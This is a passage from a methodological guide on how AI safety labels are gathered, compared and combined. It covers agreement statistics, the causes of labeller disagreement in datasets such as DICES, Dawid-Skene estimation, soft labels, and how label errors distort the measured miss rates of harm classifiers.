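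Even within one project, kappa can depend mostly on which items are labelled. For *Code as a Weapon* (2026), five judges labelled several collections of prompts used to test whether AI models will write malicious code. In four of the collections, more than 99% of the prompts received the same final label, and kappa was close to zero. In collections with a more even mix of labels, kappa was substantial to almost perfect. The paper recommends using raw agreement for the one-sided collections, but these contained so few exceptions that raw agreement can't show whether the judges would recognise one. The mixed collections are better evidence of that.

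### Agreement is not accuracy

All these measures compare labellers with each other, not with the correct answer. If every snippet has one correct answer, each split contains exactly one wrong label. The 391 splits in the injury test set therefore mean at least 391 of the 200,066 original labels, or about 0.2%, were wrong. The splits don't set an upper limit on the number of errors, because two labellers who both miss an injury count as agreeing.

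The household chatbot might produce 1,000 replies, 20 of which are dangerous. Ten tell the user to work on live wiring, and ten recommend adding vinegar to bleach, which releases chlorine gas. Both labellers flag only the wiring advice, because neither knows that mixing vinegar with bleach is dangerous. They miss half of the dangerous replies, yet raw agreement is 100%, and kappa, alpha and agreement on "Yes" are all 1. Adding a third labeller who also doesn't know about the danger would not change any of these scores.

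Agreement is also weaker evidence if the labellers have talked to each other. One confident person can persuade the rest, and if discussion settles every dispute, agreement will be 100% whatever the quality of the labels. *RupeeBias* and *Move Fast and Mend Things* therefore calculated agreement from the ratings labellers gave independently, before they discussed their differences.

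## Why do labellers disagree about what is safe?

A low agreement score shows that labellers gave different answers, but developers also need to know why. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three causes of disagreement. An operational failure occurs when a labeller misunderstands the task or carries it out badly. Policy ambiguity occurs when the definition can be read in more than one way. Value pluralism occurs when people hold different views about what is harmful. The examples in this table are illustrative and use the household chatbot.

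| Cause | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Operational failure | A user asks how to make a toxic gas and the chatbot refuses, but a labeller answers yes because of the question | Retrain the labeller and check their other work |
| Policy ambiguity | A reply tells someone to carry a wardrobe downstairs alone, and labellers disagree about whether a strained back needs a doctor | Rewrite the rule |
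| Value pluralism | A reply tells a parent to let an eight-year-old use a saw, and labellers agree on the risk but not on whether it is worth taking | Decide whose view counts |

Responding to disagreement in the wrong way wastes money, because more training won't help people who have read a vague rule carefully, and a clearer rule won't help someone who never reads it. A majority vote produces a label in all three cases, but it doesn't show why the labellers disagreed.

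Ambiguity and pluralism are hard to separate because clarifying a rule often means taking a side. The company could settle the saw example by adding a rule that children under twelve shouldn't use sharp tools. This would look like a clarification, but it would also favour the more cautious parents. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a policy that a model should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Nobody can make that phrase precise without choosing whose idea of equality to use. Once a precise rule exists, labellers who dislike it can still apply it, so they may give the same answers despite having different opinions.

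### Inferring each labeller's rule

Oesterling and colleagues infer a labeller's rule from the labels that person has already given, and call the result an annotator policy model. Asking labellers to explain every answer would take a lot of time, and psychologists have found that people often can't accurately report how they reached a decision.

The method first turns each text into a list of the concepts it contains. The researchers had a language model, GPT-4o, list the safety-relevant words and phrases in BeaverTails, a large safety dataset. They removed near-duplicates and merged related items, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition", which left 483 concepts. Another model then marked which concepts appeared in each text, about ten on average. The marks record that a text mentions a weapon, for example, but not whether the mention is harmful.

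Next, the researchers fit a simple rule to each labeller's answers. In one version, every concept has a weight of zero or more, and a text counts as unsafe if the weights of its concepts add up to a threshold or more. In the other, the rule lists combinations of concepts, and a text counts as unsafe if it contains every concept in at least one combination. In both versions, a text is safe by default and no concept can make it safer.

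Finally, they compare the rules. Suppose the method produced these rules for two of the household chatbot's labellers:

- Labeller A: (bleach and ammonia) or (live wiring)
- Labeller B: (bleach and ammonia) or (live wiring) or (ladder)

The rules differ only on ladders, so the company knows what to ask the two labellers about.

The researchers tested the method with five language models as labellers. On texts held back from the fitting, the rules matched the model's answer 71% to 83% of the time. The researchers claim more than 80% in their abstract, but only three of the five models reached that level on BeaverTails, and none exceeded it on a second dataset. Rules fitted to the datasets' own labels did better on BeaverTails, at 90% to 91%, but reached only 76% to 77% on the second dataset. The rules made of combinations flagged only 47% to 78% of the texts that a given model had called unsafe.

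The rules fitted to the language models were wrong on 17% to 29% of the BeaverTails texts, while any two of the models disagreed on 10% to 20%. A difference between two fitted rules could therefore come from the fitting rather than from the labellers.

The method did find a large difference that the researchers had created deliberately. They told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted rules matched those instructions. They also had GPT-4o edit unsafe texts to remove the concepts that a rule relied on. In most cases the labeller's answer on the edited text matched the rule's, though sometimes the edit only added a disclaimer. The method seems good enough to suggest where labellers may differ, but somebody still has to read the items.

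### What the DICES ratings show

Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to people, using the smaller of the two DICES datasets. Aroyo and colleagues had built these to measure how much safety judgements vary. Both contain conversations of up to five turns in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply, and together they hold more than 2.5 million answers to individual questions. Most labelling projects use three to five people per item, but the larger dataset has 60 to 70 ratings for each of its 990 conversations, from 173 people in India and the United States. For the smaller one, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of these raters in twelve groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four racial or ethnic groups.

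Agreement was low on the smaller dataset, for which *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) gives a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.241. Safety experts at Google also labelled those 350 conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts called 30% of the conversations unsafe when the crowd called them safe, and 4% safe when the crowd called them unsafe.

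Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, looked for differences between groups in the combined data, which covered 252 raters after unreliable ones were removed. In their opening example, a user writes "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. Of 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. 70% of the 23 Black raters called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters.

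That gap isn't typical. Across all 1,340 conversations, neither race nor gender alone made a clear difference to the ratings after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. Combinations of the two mattered more. The researchers estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to give an answer other than "safe". However, the sample included only 24 East Asian raters of any gender. Age had a strong effect, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. According to the text, each step to an older generation brought 35% fewer "safe" ratings, but according to the caption of the matching graph, "unsafe" ratings fell with age.

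*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites DICES as evidence that demographic factors systematically predict disagreement about safety. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement* compared DICES with several other datasets and found that the demographic signal was weakest for safety. Both can be right, because demographic factors can have a systematic but small effect.

Oesterling and colleagues looked for differences in reasoning instead. They fitted a rule to each rater and another to the experts' labels, then examined what the rater's rule contained that the experts' rule didn't. They found three patterns:

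- Some raters called a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot's reply was fine. The researchers classed this as an operational failure, because the task was to judge the reply.
- Some raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The policy didn't say whether a deflection was good enough, so the researchers classed this as ambiguity.
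- Some raters objected when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, which could keep the conversation going. The policy didn't cover this clearly either.

The task's wording may also have partly caused the misunderstanding. The interface highlighted the chatbot's last turn for raters to assess, but Aroyo and colleagues describe the questions as checking whether "the conversation" contains harmful content. If raters saw similar wording, some of them answered the question as written, and it would be better to fix the question before retraining anyone.

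The comparison also finds only one kind of disagreement, in which a rater is stricter than the experts because the rater's rule includes a concept that theirs doesn't. In DICES, the crowd's majority was usually more lenient than the experts, so the method's three patterns can't explain most of the mismatch. The 43,050 ratings that Oesterling and colleagues describe include those from the 19 people whom Aroyo and colleagues had excluded for poor work, so some of the unusual rules may belong to raters who weren't paying attention.

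To look for value pluralism, Oesterling and colleagues fitted rules to the majority label within each demographic group. The rule for Millennials picked out a conversation in which a user insists that the Earth is flat and the chatbot answers kindly, then asks whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Unlike raters with less education, those with a college education objected when the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. These disagreements plausibly reflect differences in values, but they could also come from differences in knowledge or in how people read the policy. The researchers acknowledge that their method shows what labellers disagree about, but not why.

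Aroyo and colleagues made a similar admission about DICES, writing that more work was needed to distinguish sincere differences of belief from noise caused by rater error, poor task design or bad items. Collecting over a hundred ratings per conversation had shown how much people disagreed, but not how much of that disagreement was noise.

### Reasons the guidelines leave out

Labellers' comments can supply some of the missing reasons. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to judge AI-generated images for bias, sexual content and violence. Each image was shown with the adversarial prompt that produced it. Comments were optional, and 424 people wrote 5,372 in total.

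Many comments gave reasons that the form had no place for. Fear was the most common emotion, with 233 mentions, some about images that the same people had marked as not harmful. People also treated technical faults as harm. One person took a distorted face as a sign of pain, while another dismissed a similar fault in a different image as "a bit of a distorted face". The instructions didn't mention image quality.

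Some labellers judged the prompt, although they had been instructed to concentrate on the image. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is. Yikes". Oesterling and colleagues found the same confusion in DICES, in a different task with different people, which suggests that labellers readily mix up what they have to judge with what they see beside it. For example, most people marked an image made from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping" as violent because the paint looked like blood, while those who relied on the prompt knew that it was paint. Neither group necessarily had unusual values, and a sentence in the guidelines about when to use the prompt would probably have resolved the disagreement.

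Wang and colleagues also asked two versions of the harm question, one about harm to the labeller and one about how harmful others would find the image. On a scale from 0 to 4, men gave an average of 0.77 for themselves and 1.13 for others, and women gave 0.98 and 1.21. Changing the question raised men's average by 0.36, more than the 0.21 gap between men and women on the first question. A definition that asks only "Is this harmful?" leaves each labeller to decide which of the two questions to answer.

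The researchers tested whether the gap between men and women arose because women reacted more strongly to images of women. They removed 350 images that were sexual or about gender, and the gap hardly changed.

The comments don't represent all labellers equally. Ninety people left more than 20 each, so 14% of the labellers wrote at least 35% of the comments. Reasons given mainly by frequent commenters will look more common than they are.

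Asking for reasons can also change the answers. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 people reflected on their lived experience as part of the task and 44 did not. Those who reflected gave higher harm ratings, averaging 3.12 against 2.78 on a five-point scale, and agreed less with each other, with an alpha of 0.066 against 0.111. The exercise may have brought out real differences that people normally keep out of their labels. Or it may simply have encouraged everyone to see more harm, since ratings rose by 0.28 among people with relevant lived experience and by 0.40 among those without it.

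### Is disagreement information or error?

Many researchers now argue that disagreement between labellers contains useful information, which developers lose when they reduce several labels to one. Part of the evidence comes from a simpler task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who found that disagreement on this task persisted as they collected more ratings, so noise alone couldn't explain it.

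*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tested whether labellers had misread the items, using a dataset of social media posts in which each labeller had highlighted the words that justified their answer. When two labellers disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, they had usually highlighted many of the same words, and a noticeable number of pairs had highlighted exactly the same ones. They had noticed the same evidence, so careless reading is an unlikely explanation for their disagreement. But this doesn't show that they had different values, because two people who remember a vague rule differently would also highlight the same words. The paper doesn't treat a further comparison as evidence of value differences because the result wasn't statistically significant.

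If people have different standards, each person's answers should be predictable from their other answers. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100, using their own values. A language model given 100 of a person's ratings predicted the rest with an average error of about 20 points, compared with about 25 points when it was given the group's average ratings instead. Random mistakes can't produce this improvement, because they are unpredictable. Some of it may come from learning how each person uses the scale, though, since one person's 60 may mean the same as another's 80.

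The opposing view suits a prescriptive project like Redwood's. Under Ziegler and colleagues' rule, a labeller who answers "No" for a broken arm is wrong, whatever their values. Keeping that answer as a minority perspective would only train the classifier to miss broken arms.

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) supports this view with data on chatbot safety. The researchers gave labellers long written definitions and asked about the user's intent. Three labellers disagreed on about 4% of conversations for harassment, but on 30% for non-violent crime. The researchers then read all 91 conversations on which the human majority differed from a majority of three language models. They found two systematic errors in the human labels and thought better training would probably reduce one of them. But they read only conversations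 on which people and models differed, and had already decided that the written definition was right.

Training and guidelines seem to increase agreement between labellers. The ratings behind *Just a strange pic* came from a varied crowd, and *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) puts that crowd's agreement at only 0.24. Five experts rated the same images, and *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) reports that on average 4.09 of the five gave the same rating. The two figures aren't directly comparable. If the experts had only two answers to choose from, five people choosing at random would average 3.44.

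Experts can also disagree for reasons that training won't remove. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* examines how mental health experts judged the safety of AI replies, and attributes their disagreement to different professional frameworks and norms, not to demographics. Two therapists from different schools of therapy may both apply their training correctly and still give opposite answers.

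Whether a disagreement is an error depends partly on whether the guidelines are prescriptive or descriptive. Li and colleagues asked for people's own views, so their labellers could be careless but couldn't break a rule. Under a prescriptive definition, disagreement is an error wherever the rule gives an answer. The injury rule gives a clear answer for most ordinary stories, which probably explains why labellers so rarely split on them. Many of the adversarial snippets were borderline under the rule, so some of the splits on them were mistakes and others arose because the rule didn't settle the answer.

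DICES is harder to classify because its raters were chosen for their varied backgrounds but answered detailed questions based on a company's safety policy. The crowd got about a third of the conversations wrong if the policy is the standard, but the experts may be the ones who misjudged them if the aim is to learn what the public considers safe.

There is only weak evidence that a demographically balanced group of labellers is enough to preserve real differences. In Li and colleagues' data, people's demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis allowed the traits to interact, while features of the prompts explained 27%. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which traits such as age, income and politics also explained only a limited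 share of the differences between labellers.

*Who and What?* (2026), a study of toxicity ratings, found that the only labeller characteristics with a consistent effect across all three splits of the data were attitudes to the particular item, such as whether the labeller thought it should be removed. Asking whether an item should be removed is almost the same as asking whether it is toxic, so this finding explains little. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that most such analyses of safety datasets consider either demographics or geography and culture, and rarely both, so they may also have missed some reasons for disagreement.

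A balanced set of labellers still helps with items like the one about the lynching tree, where people from a group with a particular history may recognise a harm that others overlook. But two people of the same age, race and gender can easily have different standards, and developers won't see that unless they also keep each person's labels.

### How a project can tell

The number of labellers who disagree is a useful clue to the cause, but only when there are many labellers. If each labeller makes a random slip on 10% of items, about ten out of 100 would give the wrong answer on a given item, and more than 20 would be very unusual. If 40 dissent, random slips can't be the reason, though those 40 may still have misunderstood the task in the same way, as some of the DICES raters did. With three labellers, the same slip rate would produce a split on 27% of items, so a single two-to-one vote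 is almost no evidence about the cause.

Most projects can't afford 100 labels per item, but they can return a sample of disputed items to the people who labelled them. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, annotators classified their own disagreements. They had originally given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and marked answers that could both be true, agreement was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, and the annotators usually accepted that the other person had understood the comment and the guidelines in a valid way. These results give both sides of the dispute some support, since many apparent disagreements disappeared on inspection and most of the rest weren't mistakes.

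The household chatbot's company could do something similar with 50 disputed replies. It would ask each labeller, separately, what the written rule implies and what they personally think. Then it would show them the relevant line of the guide and ask about the rule again.

| What happens | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| A labeller changes their answer about the rule after seeing the line | Operational failure |
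| Labellers have read the same line and still disagree about what it implies | Policy ambiguity |
| Labellers agree about the rule but have different personal views | Value pluralism |

When the company sends replies back to labellers, it should include some on which everyone agreed. Otherwise labellers will guess that they made a mistake on every returned reply, and some will change a good answer. For the replies that look ambiguous, the company can then rewrite the rule and give the old version to half of a group of new labellers and the new version to the other half. If the new wording removes the disagreement, the old wording probably caused it.

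The personal answers are useful even when everyone applies the rule correctly. If all the labellers say the rule permits an eight-year-old to use a saw, their labels will match even if half of them think the rule shouldn't permit it. The company needs a record of that objection to decide whether to keep the rule, change it, or ask parents who use the chatbot what they would want.

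## How should several labels for one item be combined?

Even if a company understands why its labellers disagree, it may still have to give its classifier one answer for each item. The rule for combining the labels determines which mistakes reach the classifier.

### The injury project's rules

Ziegler and colleagues used different rules for training and testing. The 89% of training snippets with a single label simply kept it. When a snippet had several labels and they differed, the researchers applied three rules in order:

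1. If a member of Redwood's staff had labelled the snippet, the staff label won.
2. Otherwise, the most common answer won.
3. If there was a tie, the most injurious of the tied answers won, with "Yes" above "Unsure" and "Unsure" above "No".

With one label per snippet, a project can afford to label many more snippets, but every labelling mistake goes straight into the training data. The staff rule favours the people who wrote the definition and presumably knew it best, but it also lets one staff member's mistake override any number of contractors. The paper doesn't describe what happened if two staff members disagreed.

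The researchers trained on "Unsure" as injurious, so under the tie rule a snippet with two contractor labels counted as injurious if either contractor said "Yes" or "Unsure". This catches injuries that one contractor missed, but also keeps one contractor's false alarms.

The second rule could work against that caution. Suppose four contractors answered "Yes", "Unsure", "No" and "No". The most common answer is "No", so the snippet counts as harmless. If the researchers had converted "Unsure" to "Yes" before counting, the vote would have been tied at two each and the snippet would have counted as injurious. Probably few snippets had enough labels for this to matter, but researchers who offer an "unsure" option should decide whether to convert "Unsure" answers before or after the vote.

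For the test set, two people labelled every snippet, and a more trusted auditor decided when they disagreed. This took 200,457 labels, where three per snippet would have taken 300,099. Under a majority rule, skipping the third label when the first two agree doesn't change the result. The tie rule would have been a bad choice here because it would have added every doubtful snippet to the injuries the classifier was supposed to catch, and a test set needs correct labels both for snippets that show injuries and for those that don't.

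### Comparing the rules

Suppose a project has 100,000 items, of which 2,400 are harmful. Each labeller misses 10% of the harmful items and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. Two labellers both miss a harmful item 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. A majority vote of three labellers misses it when at least two of them do, which happens 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of the time.

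| Rule | Labels needed | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 100,000 | 240 | 976 |
| Yes if either of two people says yes | 200,000 | 24 | 1,942 |
| Yes only if both people say yes | 200,000 | 456 | 10 |
| Majority of three, with the third asked only on splits | about 202,400 | 67 | 29 |
| Two people, with a perfect judge for splits | about 202,400 | 24 | 10 |

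The "either" rule misses a tenth as many harmful items as a single label does, but 45% of the items it flags are harmless. A majority vote misses 43 more harmful items than the "either" rule but makes about 1,900 fewer false flags. The "either" rule is therefore better only if a miss is more than about 44 times as bad as a false flag, or if the project can't afford the 2,400 extra labels that a majority vote needs.

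When two people disagree on an item, the chance that it is harmful depends on how common harmful items are. With these error rates, that chance is 18%, but it would be about 50% if 10% of all the items were harmful, as in the injury project's initial training set. Counting ties as "Yes" therefore exaggerates much less in that set than it would for ordinary stories.

The last row shows why a trusted judge is worth paying for. The judge reads only about 2,400 items, yet the final labels have as few misses as the "either" rule and as few false flags as the "both" rule. A real judge would make some mistakes, though, and the items two labellers disagree on are probably harder than average.

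### When labellers make the same mistakes

In practice, labellers' mistakes are often not independent. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) mentions a project in which annotators marking names in text tended to miss the same hard-to-recognise names.

Suppose that 120 of the 2,400 harmful items are so hard that every labeller misses them. Each labeller still misses 240 items, with the other 120 misses spread over the easier items. A majority of three now misses about 138 items instead of 67, and the "either" rule misses about 126 instead of 24. Even a thousand labellers would miss the 120 hard items, and they would agree unanimously on all of them.

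A majority vote can miss more dangers than a single labeller would. If 70% of labellers would miss a certain kind of danger, a majority of three misses it 78% of the time. The "either" rule with two labellers misses it 49% of the time, because only one of them has to recognise the danger. If none of the household chatbot's labellers knows that mixing bleach and vinegar is dangerous, hiring one person who does will help more than hiring ten who don't, but only under a rule that lets that person's label override the others.

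### Estimating how reliable each labeller is

A majority vote gives a careless labeller as much weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate people's error rates without knowing the correct answers. They were trying to reconcile the records of several doctors who had taken the same patient's history and recorded it differently.

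If you knew the correct answers, you could count each labeller's errors. If you knew the error rates, you could calculate the most likely answers. Dawid and Skene's method starts with rough answers and alternates between the two calculations. For a yes-or-no question, the steps are:

1. For each item, set p, the estimated probability that it is harmful, to the share of its labels that are "Yes".
2. Set the prevalence π to the average of p. For each labeller, estimate the rate s at which they say "Yes" to harmful items, and the rate f at which they say "Yes" to harmless ones:

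   s = (sum of p over items they called harmful) / (sum of p over all items they labelled)

   f = (sum of 1 − p over items they called harmful) / (sum of 1 − p over all items they labelled)

3. Recalculate p for each item:

   H = π × (s for each labeller who said "Yes") × (1 − s for each who said "No")

   N = (1 − π) × (f for each labeller who said "Yes") × (1 − f for each who said "No")

   p = H / (H + N)

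4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates hardly change.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara label ten of the household chatbot's replies. All three flag two replies, Cara alone flags three others, and nobody flags the remaining five. In step 1, the replies that only Cara flagged get a p of 1/3. In step 2, π is 0.3. Ann and Ben each get s = 0.67 and f = 0, while Cara gets s = 1 and f = 0.29. In step 3, H is 0.3 × 0.33 × 0.33 × 1 = 0.033 and N is 0.7 × 1 × 1 × 0.29 = 0.2, so p falls to 0.14. The next two rounds lower it to 0.03 and then 0.001, so under this method Cara counts as flagging too much.

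The method gives the same answers as a majority vote in that example, but it can also overrule a majority. Passonneau and Carpenter work through a case with two categories, which can be read as harmful and harmless. One item in five is harmful. Two labellers say "Yes" to 75% and 65% of harmful items, but also to 40% and 30% of harmless ones. A third says "Yes" to 90% of harmful items and 20% of harmless ones. If the first two say "Yes" to an item and the third says "No", the probability that the item is harmful is 11%.

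The method also handles some bad labellers sensibly. Someone who says "Yes" 90% of the time whatever the item contains has equal values of s and f, so their labels don't affect the result. Someone who flags too much but does respond to the content still provides information, because their rare "No" is strong evidence that an item is harmless.

Passonneau and Carpenter tested the method on a task where people chose the meaning of a word in a sentence. They collected labels from up to 25 crowd workers per sentence, for less than half the cost of the conventional approach with trained annotators. The method assigned labels with high estimated certainty to most sentences, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. However, these estimates come from the model itself, so they are only as reliable as its assumptions.

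*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states two of these assumptions. One is that labellers behave the same way throughout, which fails when their thresholds drift as harm becomes rarer. The other is that their errors are independent given the true answer, which fails on hard items. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out that the model doesn't account for how difficult an item is.

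In the example of the ten replies, Cara could be a chemist, and the three replies that only she flagged could recommend adding vinegar to bleach. The labels would be the same, so the calculation would be too. The method would lower its estimate of Cara's reliability because she knew something the others didn't, and it would put the probability that the three dangerous replies are harmless at 99.9%. A simple vote would also get them wrong, but the two-to-one split would show that the result was doubtful.

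Error rates are also hard to estimate when each person has labelled few items. If injuries were as rare as in the injury test set, someone who labelled 50 snippets would have seen about one, which is too few to estimate how often they miss an injury. The model needs two error rates per person for a yes-or-no question and six for a question with three answers. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) therefore proposes variants that overfit less, meaning that chance patterns in a small sample affect their estimates less. According to *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019), other researchers have grouped labellers with similar error patterns, or estimated a single accuracy figure for each person.

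Two labellers may also be too few to give the model a unique solution, even when each has labelled thousands of items. If both answer yes or no for every item, the data consist of four counts, or three independent proportions. The model has five unknowns (the prevalence and two rates for each person), so many different solutions fit equally well. Three labellers provide seven independent proportions for seven unknowns. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) warns that nobody had established whether Dawid and Skene's original procedure could find a unique solution when many labels are missing.

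Items with known answers can fill this gap. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method to combine answers from only two labellers, both language models. It took its starting error rates from 400 human-labelled items and assumed that each model was right more often than wrong.

Inferring the answers from labellers' error rates would probably have helped the injury project little. Its test labellers disagreed so rarely that one trusted person could read every item they disagreed on, which is more reliable. The method is more useful when a large crowd labels many items and there are too many disagreements to read.

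### Keeping the spread of labels

Developers can also avoid choosing an answer and train on a probability, known as a soft label. *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022) describes the simplest version, in which the soft label is the share of votes each answer received. If two of three people say "Yes", the item is labelled 0.67. A classifier that predicts p for an item with soft label q is then trained to minimise

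−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p equals q.

The argument for using soft labels is strongest when developers want to know what people think. For the conversation about a lynching tree that Homan and colleagues describe, a soft label of 0.59 preserves the disagreement between raters that a majority vote of "unsafe" would hide.

Under a prescriptive definition, the developers instead want the probability that the rule is met, and the share of votes can be a poor estimate of it. With the error rates and prevalence in the table above, an item with two "Yes" votes out of three (67%) is 95% likely to be harmful, and an item with one (33%) is about 2% likely to be. Dawid and Skene's p is a better soft label for this purpose, provided that the labellers' errors are independent.

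Soft labels also don't always require several labels per item. If 30% of people would call each of 1,000 similar replies harmful, labelling each reply once gives about 300 "Yes" labels, and a classifier that can't tell the replies apart does best by predicting 0.3 for all of them. Taking the majority of three labels gives only about 216, which hides some of the disagreement. A developer with a fixed budget may do better to label more training items once each. Several labels per item are more valuable in a test set, where each answer has to be right.

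A very strict threshold removes much of the benefit of soft labels. If one careless person in ten says "Yes" to a harmless snippet, its soft label is 0.1. The final injury classifier's threshold was far below that, so a classifier that had learned this label accurately would still reject the snippet, just as it would if all ten had said "Yes".

Developers who store each person's answer with an anonymous identifier can choose a rule after they collect the labels. They can apply a majority vote, a cautious tie rule and Dawid and Skene's method to the same labels, and compare the resulting classifiers.

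### Who settles a split?

Most recent safety datasets combine labels by vote and refer whatever the vote can't settle to a more senior person. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tests AI tutors with questions designed to tempt them into bad teaching, such as giving away the answer. Three crowd workers judged whether each item matched the risk it was meant to show, answering "Aligned", "Not Aligned" or "Unsure". In 152 of 3,600 cases (4.2%), all three gave different answers, and a senior researcher decided.

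The workers could split three ways only because they had a third answer to choose from, since three yes-or-no votes always produce a majority. The 4.2% leaves out every two-to-one split, so it is a poor measure of how often the workers disagreed. The total may also be wrong. The paper reports that 24 workers each labelled 150 items, which makes 3,600 labels, or three each for only 1,200 items. If the 152 cases came from 1,200 items, the rate would be 12.7%.

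In 57 of 1,500 cases in Hazra and colleagues' study, undergraduates had accepted a question as valid but a doctoral student thought it didn't match its assigned risk. The senior researcher removed 21 of these questions and kept 36, flagging that they could belong to more than one category. Flagging ambiguous items is usually better than removing them, because a test without them makes models look more reliable than they are.

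A senior judge's authority can be a problem if others simply defer to it. For their dataset of requests with images, He and colleagues had a lead adjudicator and a separate language model each propose an answer to a disputed item. Three annotators who hadn't been involved then voted on the proposals without knowing their source. The team also used a model's assessment to flag further items for review, which could catch some mistakes that both human labellers had made. The procedure requires a lot of extra work. The two labellers initially disagreed on the action in about 4,000 of 27,819 cases, so three votes on each would add about 12,000 judgements.

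Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, reduced costs by first getting just one human score, from 1 (safe) to 10 (unsafe), for each of 11,100 chatbot replies. If that score and the scores of two language models spanned more than two points, two more people reviewed the reply without seeing the models' scores. The final label was the band containing most of the human scores: safe (1 to 4), suspicious (5 to 6) or unsafe (7 to 10).

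The trigger for further review depends on the range of the scores and ignores the bands. If the person scores a reply 6 and the models score it 7 and 8, the range is only two points, so the reply gets no further review and stays "suspicious", although both models called it unsafe. If the scores are 1, 4 and 4, two more people review the reply, although all three scores are in the safe band. A trigger based on the bands would send the first reply for review and skip the second.

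## How are label errors found, and how much do they matter?

Whatever method is used to combine labellers' answers, some of the resulting labels will be wrong. A label error is a recorded label that differs from the one the definition would give if applied correctly. In a test set, the effect of an error depends on how the classifier labelled that item.

| Recorded label | Correct label | Classifier | Effect on the test |
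|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmful | Passes it | Hides a miss |
| Harmless | Harmful | Flags it | Turns a correct flag into a false positive |
| Harmful | Harmless | Passes it | Records a miss that never happened |
| Harmful | Harmless | Flags it | Hides a false positive |

The most dangerous label errors are harms that both labellers miss, because they make the classifier look safer than it is. If both overlook an injury, the test set lists the snippet as harmless, and a classifier that also labels it harmless is scored as correct.

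### Why a few errors matter when failures are rare

The injury classifiers each missed two or three of 2,447 labelled injuries. Two misses give a false negative rate of 0.08%, with a 95% confidence interval (a range that allows for luck in which snippets the researchers drew) of about 0.01% to 0.30%. Three misses give 0.12%, with an interval of about 0.03% to 0.36%. These intervals, calculated from the paper's counts, overlap too much to show which classifier was best, and one wrong label could change the ranking. They also don't account for errors in the labels.

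The false positive rate is much less sensitive to label errors because it is based on about 23,900 flagged snippets. If 20 of the snippets labelled harmless were really injurious, correcting them could multiply the false negative rate by ten, but it would change the false positive rate of 24.5% by less than 0.02 percentage points.

Ziegler and colleagues also estimated how often the filtered story generator would produce an injurious sentence. For the final classifier, the estimate was 2.2 sentences in 100,000, with an interval from 0 to 5.6. In use, the generator retries each prompt until the classifier accepts a completion, but prompts whose completions are mostly rejected contribute few accepted ones to the test. To correct for this, the researchers generated 100 more completions for each prompt and weighted the prompt by the inverse of its acceptance rate. A prompt with five acceptances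 in 100 got a weight of 20, and the largest possible weight was 100.

They warned that the interval was probably too narrow, because their sample could easily have missed a few failures with large weights. A label error could hide such a failure too. The weights should add up to roughly 100,000, the number of prompts, so in an extreme case, correcting one wrong label on an injury with a weight of 100 would raise the estimate from about 2 in 100,000 to about 100 in 100,000.

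### How many injuries could both labellers have missed?

The 391 disagreements allow a rough estimate. The following is an illustration, not a result from the paper. Suppose that every disagreement was over a real injury that one labeller missed. Both labellers then noticed the other 2,056 of the 2,447 labelled injuries. If N is the true number of injuries and each labeller misses a share m of them:

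N(1 − m)² = 2,056

2Nm(1 − m) = 391

Dividing the second equation by the first gives 2m / (1 − m) = 0.19, so m is about 8.7% and N is about 2,466. If the labellers' misses are independent, both of them miss about 19 injuries (Nm²). The test set would record all 19 as harmless, which is more than the two or three misses the researchers counted.

The effect on the final classifier's false negative rate depends on how many of the 19 it passed.

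| Overlooked injuries that the classifier passes | True misses | True false negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.08% |
| 5 | 7 | 0.28% |
| 14 | 16 | 0.65% |
| 19 | 21 | 0.85% |

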